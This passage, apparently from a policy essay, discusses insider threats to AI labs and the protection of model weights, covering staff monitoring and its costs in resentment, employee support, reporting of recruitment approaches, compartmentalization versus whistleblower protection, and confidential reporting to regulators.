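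Competition makes it harder for labs to accept the burdens of vetting and monitoring. Will DePue, a researcher who left OpenAI in April 2026, wrote that AI leaders "can't sacrifice velocity for security". To protect weights, at least, a lab can spare most of its staff these burdens. If only 20 people can copy the files, only those 20 need to accept travel rules and repeated checks. The lab can pay them for the inconvenience and let them move to other work if their circumstances change.

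### Monitoring and resentment

The monitoring software at level 3 learns each account's normal activity and raises an alert when that activity changes, such as when the account suddenly reads more data. At level 4, a security team also compares building-entry records, travel, unusual meetings and the contents of messages. Under Anthropic's privacy policy, the company may monitor everything its staff create, send, download or store on its systems, as far as the law permits.

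Software that flags unusual behavior can detect when an employee has been deceived as well as when one has been recruited, because an outsider using a stolen account rarely behaves like its owner. It is less effective against a planted insider, who can establish suspicious habits early enough that the software learns them as normal. AI agents also make normal behavior harder to define, since an engineer who starts ten of them may read more files in an hour than in the previous month. As long as recruited employees are rare, most of the people the software flags will be innocent.

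Some research suggests that monitoring can make behaviour worse. Fortune (2022) describes a study of 200 American employees in which monitoring made people feel less responsible for their own conduct and more likely to act against their own moral standards. In a separate study of about 100 employees, monitored workers were more likely to take unapproved breaks and disregard instructions, but this could be because employers tend to monitor workers who already break the rules.

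The effect of monitoring seems to depend on its purpose. Thiel, McClean and colleagues (2024), in *Surveilling Employees Erodes Trust -- and Puts Managers in a Bind*, report two studies in which performance fell and misconduct rose when supervisors used monitoring to control people. They contrast this with using the data to give feedback that helps employees develop. None of this research concerns espionage, and minor misconduct, such as taking a long lunch out of irritation, is very different from giving a model to a foreign government.

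A lab can still ask how much resentment would cancel the benefit of monitoring. Suppose, with invented figures, that 100 employees across many labs would steal if nobody monitored them, and that monitoring stops 30% of those who try. If resentment raises the number who try to 120, 84 succeed, so monitoring still helps. If it raises the number to 150, 105 succeed, which is more than without monitoring. The two effects cancel out when resentment increases the number who try by about 43%. Resentment would probably have to be severe to increase serious theft attempts that much, but if monitoring stops very few attempts, much milder resentment could outweigh the benefit.

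This favours monitoring the weights closely and the staff lightly. A lab can log every attempt to open or copy the files without reading private messages, and the same rule applies to the chief executive and a new engineer. Reading messages is much more intrusive and gives a weaker signal. If a lab investigates an employee, it should look as hard for evidence of innocence as for evidence of guilt, and provide a way to appeal.

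### Support, and an easy way to report an approach

Treating staff well may reduce the number who want to harm their employer. Moore and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute (2016) tested this idea by surveying people who work on insider threats. Each respondent estimated how supportive their organization was, how fairly it treated staff, and how often employees used computers to steal from it or sabotage it.

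The more supportive organizations had less misconduct. When the researchers averaged each organization's answers on five-point scales, a support score one point higher went with a misconduct score about one point lower (slope −1.04, 95% confidence interval −2.71 to −0.41). Fairness was more weakly linked to misconduct (slope −0.35). Before the survey, the researchers examined three cases of disgruntled insiders. All three insiders felt unsupported by their organization, but only one got on badly with colleagues.

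The survey is weak evidence that support prevents theft. Only 23 organizations gave usable answers, each through one person, and the researchers didn't choose them at random. 22% of the respondents answered every question, and the researchers filled the gaps with estimates. Because the same person rated both support and misconduct, someone unhappy with their employer might have rated support too low and misconduct too high. Theft could also make a workplace harsher, rather than a harsh workplace leading to theft.

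The researchers then simulated a company with about 1,000 staff, of whom roughly 150 were disgruntled at any time. The company had about six insider incidents in 20 years. When employees became dissatisfied half as often and recovered 50% more often, incidents fell by half. This result follows largely from the model's assumption that a fixed 0.2% of disgruntled staff attack each year, so it illustrates the theory more than it tests it.

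Support may help an employee who is angry, in debt or frightened for a relative, but it won't change the purpose of a planted insider. Unlike most security measures, support has mostly good side effects. A lab that handles complaints fairly and helps staff through a crisis will probably keep more of them, even if it prevents no thefts. Clearance questions about mental health treatment could undermine this support by discouraging people from getting help.

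The most useful form of support may be an easy way to report a suspicious approach. In MITRE's test with mock recruiter messages, at most 39% of employees reported them, so there is plenty of room to improve. Suppose that an outsider approaches three employees, who all refuse and decide independently whether to tell the lab. If each has a 20% chance of reporting the approach, the lab hears about it 49% of the time. At 40%, it hears about it 78% of the time. (These figures are invented.)

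Employees will report many harmless recruiters, but these false alarms do little harm because they don't accuse a colleague. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* recommends confidential channels for employees who think someone is targeting them. Confidentiality matters most to an employee under threat, who may fear losing their job as much as they fear the person threatening them. The lab should also accept reports from people who have already made a mistake, since an employee who has taken one small payment has a strong reason to hide it if the only response is dismissal.

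### Compartments and whistleblowers

A lab can also limit what each employee knows. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues call this compartmentalization and illustrate it with an invented researcher who is choosing training data and needs to know how the data affects another team's secret method. With no compartments, a colleague pastes the whole method into a chat channel that dozens of people can read. At level 2, the other team's leader sends only a summary of the relevant part. At level 3, the computer systems enforce the separation, each compartment has a codeword, and the first summary sent between the two teams sets off an alert. At level 5, people in the most sensitive compartments work in no others.

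According to AsiaOne, anybody who could read OpenAI's main code repository could see details of many projects unrelated to their own work. The repository's size and complexity may have deterred some thieves, but AI agents can search through that much material, which makes such broad access riskier than it used to be. OpenAI says it keeps its weights and much of its most sensitive work elsewhere under strict controls. Weights need fewer internal boundaries than ideas, because the lab mainly has to protect one set of files.

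Compartments can harm safety, because researchers often need to combine ideas from several teams, and people who can't see another team's work can't warn anyone about it. Confidentiality agreements and publication reviews may also discourage employees from speaking out. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues include a protected channel for whistleblowers at level 2, before any of the stricter measures. OpenAI's employees had warned about its security for years, so a lab that silences complaints may lose some of its best information about its weaknesses.

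A dispute in October 2026 shows how hard it can be to tell a leak from a safety concern. The Next Web's *OpenAI cuts ties with three staff over sensitive information, WSJ reports* (2026) says that two safety researchers and a programme manager left after allegedly giving company details, including some about how OpenAI's systems are built, to an outside group that tests AI models. OpenAI said that the three had mishandled information outside its established procedures. It had also promised to let outside groups test its top models sooner. Without knowing what the employees shared and why, outsiders can't tell whether the company was protecting its secrets or discouraging scrutiny, and other staff may conclude that it was discouraging scrutiny even if it wasn't.

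This conflict is much smaller for weights than for ideas. An employee may need to reveal a test result, an email or part of a design to expose a danger, but hardly ever needs to hand over a copy of the model. A lab can therefore forbid any copying of the weights while generously protecting staff who report safety concerns to a regulator or the board. The two rules are easier to defend if the lab writes them separately, so that nobody mistakes a safety report for theft.

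### Telling regulators without helping an attacker

Outsiders can't judge a lab's promises about its staff without some details, but the details might help a thief. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* proposes that labs send these details to regulators in a confidential annex, separate from the public account of how their models behave. The annex would describe the vetting for high-risk jobs and the training against deception and coercion. It would also give the approximate number of people with each kind of access, any security violations, and the number of employees flagged as possible risks, as far as employment and privacy law allow. The laws in California and New York leave developers much more freedom over what to include than this proposal would.

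Secrecy of this kind makes the public depend on the regulator. The guide acknowledges that reports are useful only to the extent that the regulator can assess them, and a small office without security specialists might accept a weak programme that looks good on paper. Some facts are fairly safe to publish, such as the limit on outgoing data, which still slows down a thief who knows it, and the number of people who can copy the weights, which doesn't reveal their names. Alarm thresholds are less safe to publish, because a thief who learned them could stay just below them.

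The number of flagged employees is among the least informative entries, even in a confidential report, because a lab with several recruited insiders may flag hardly more people than a lab with none. The guide also asks for penetration tests in which testers act as insiders backed by a foreign intelligence service. If trusted employees tried to take out a dummy file as large as the real weights, the regulator could see how far they got and how long the lab took to notice.
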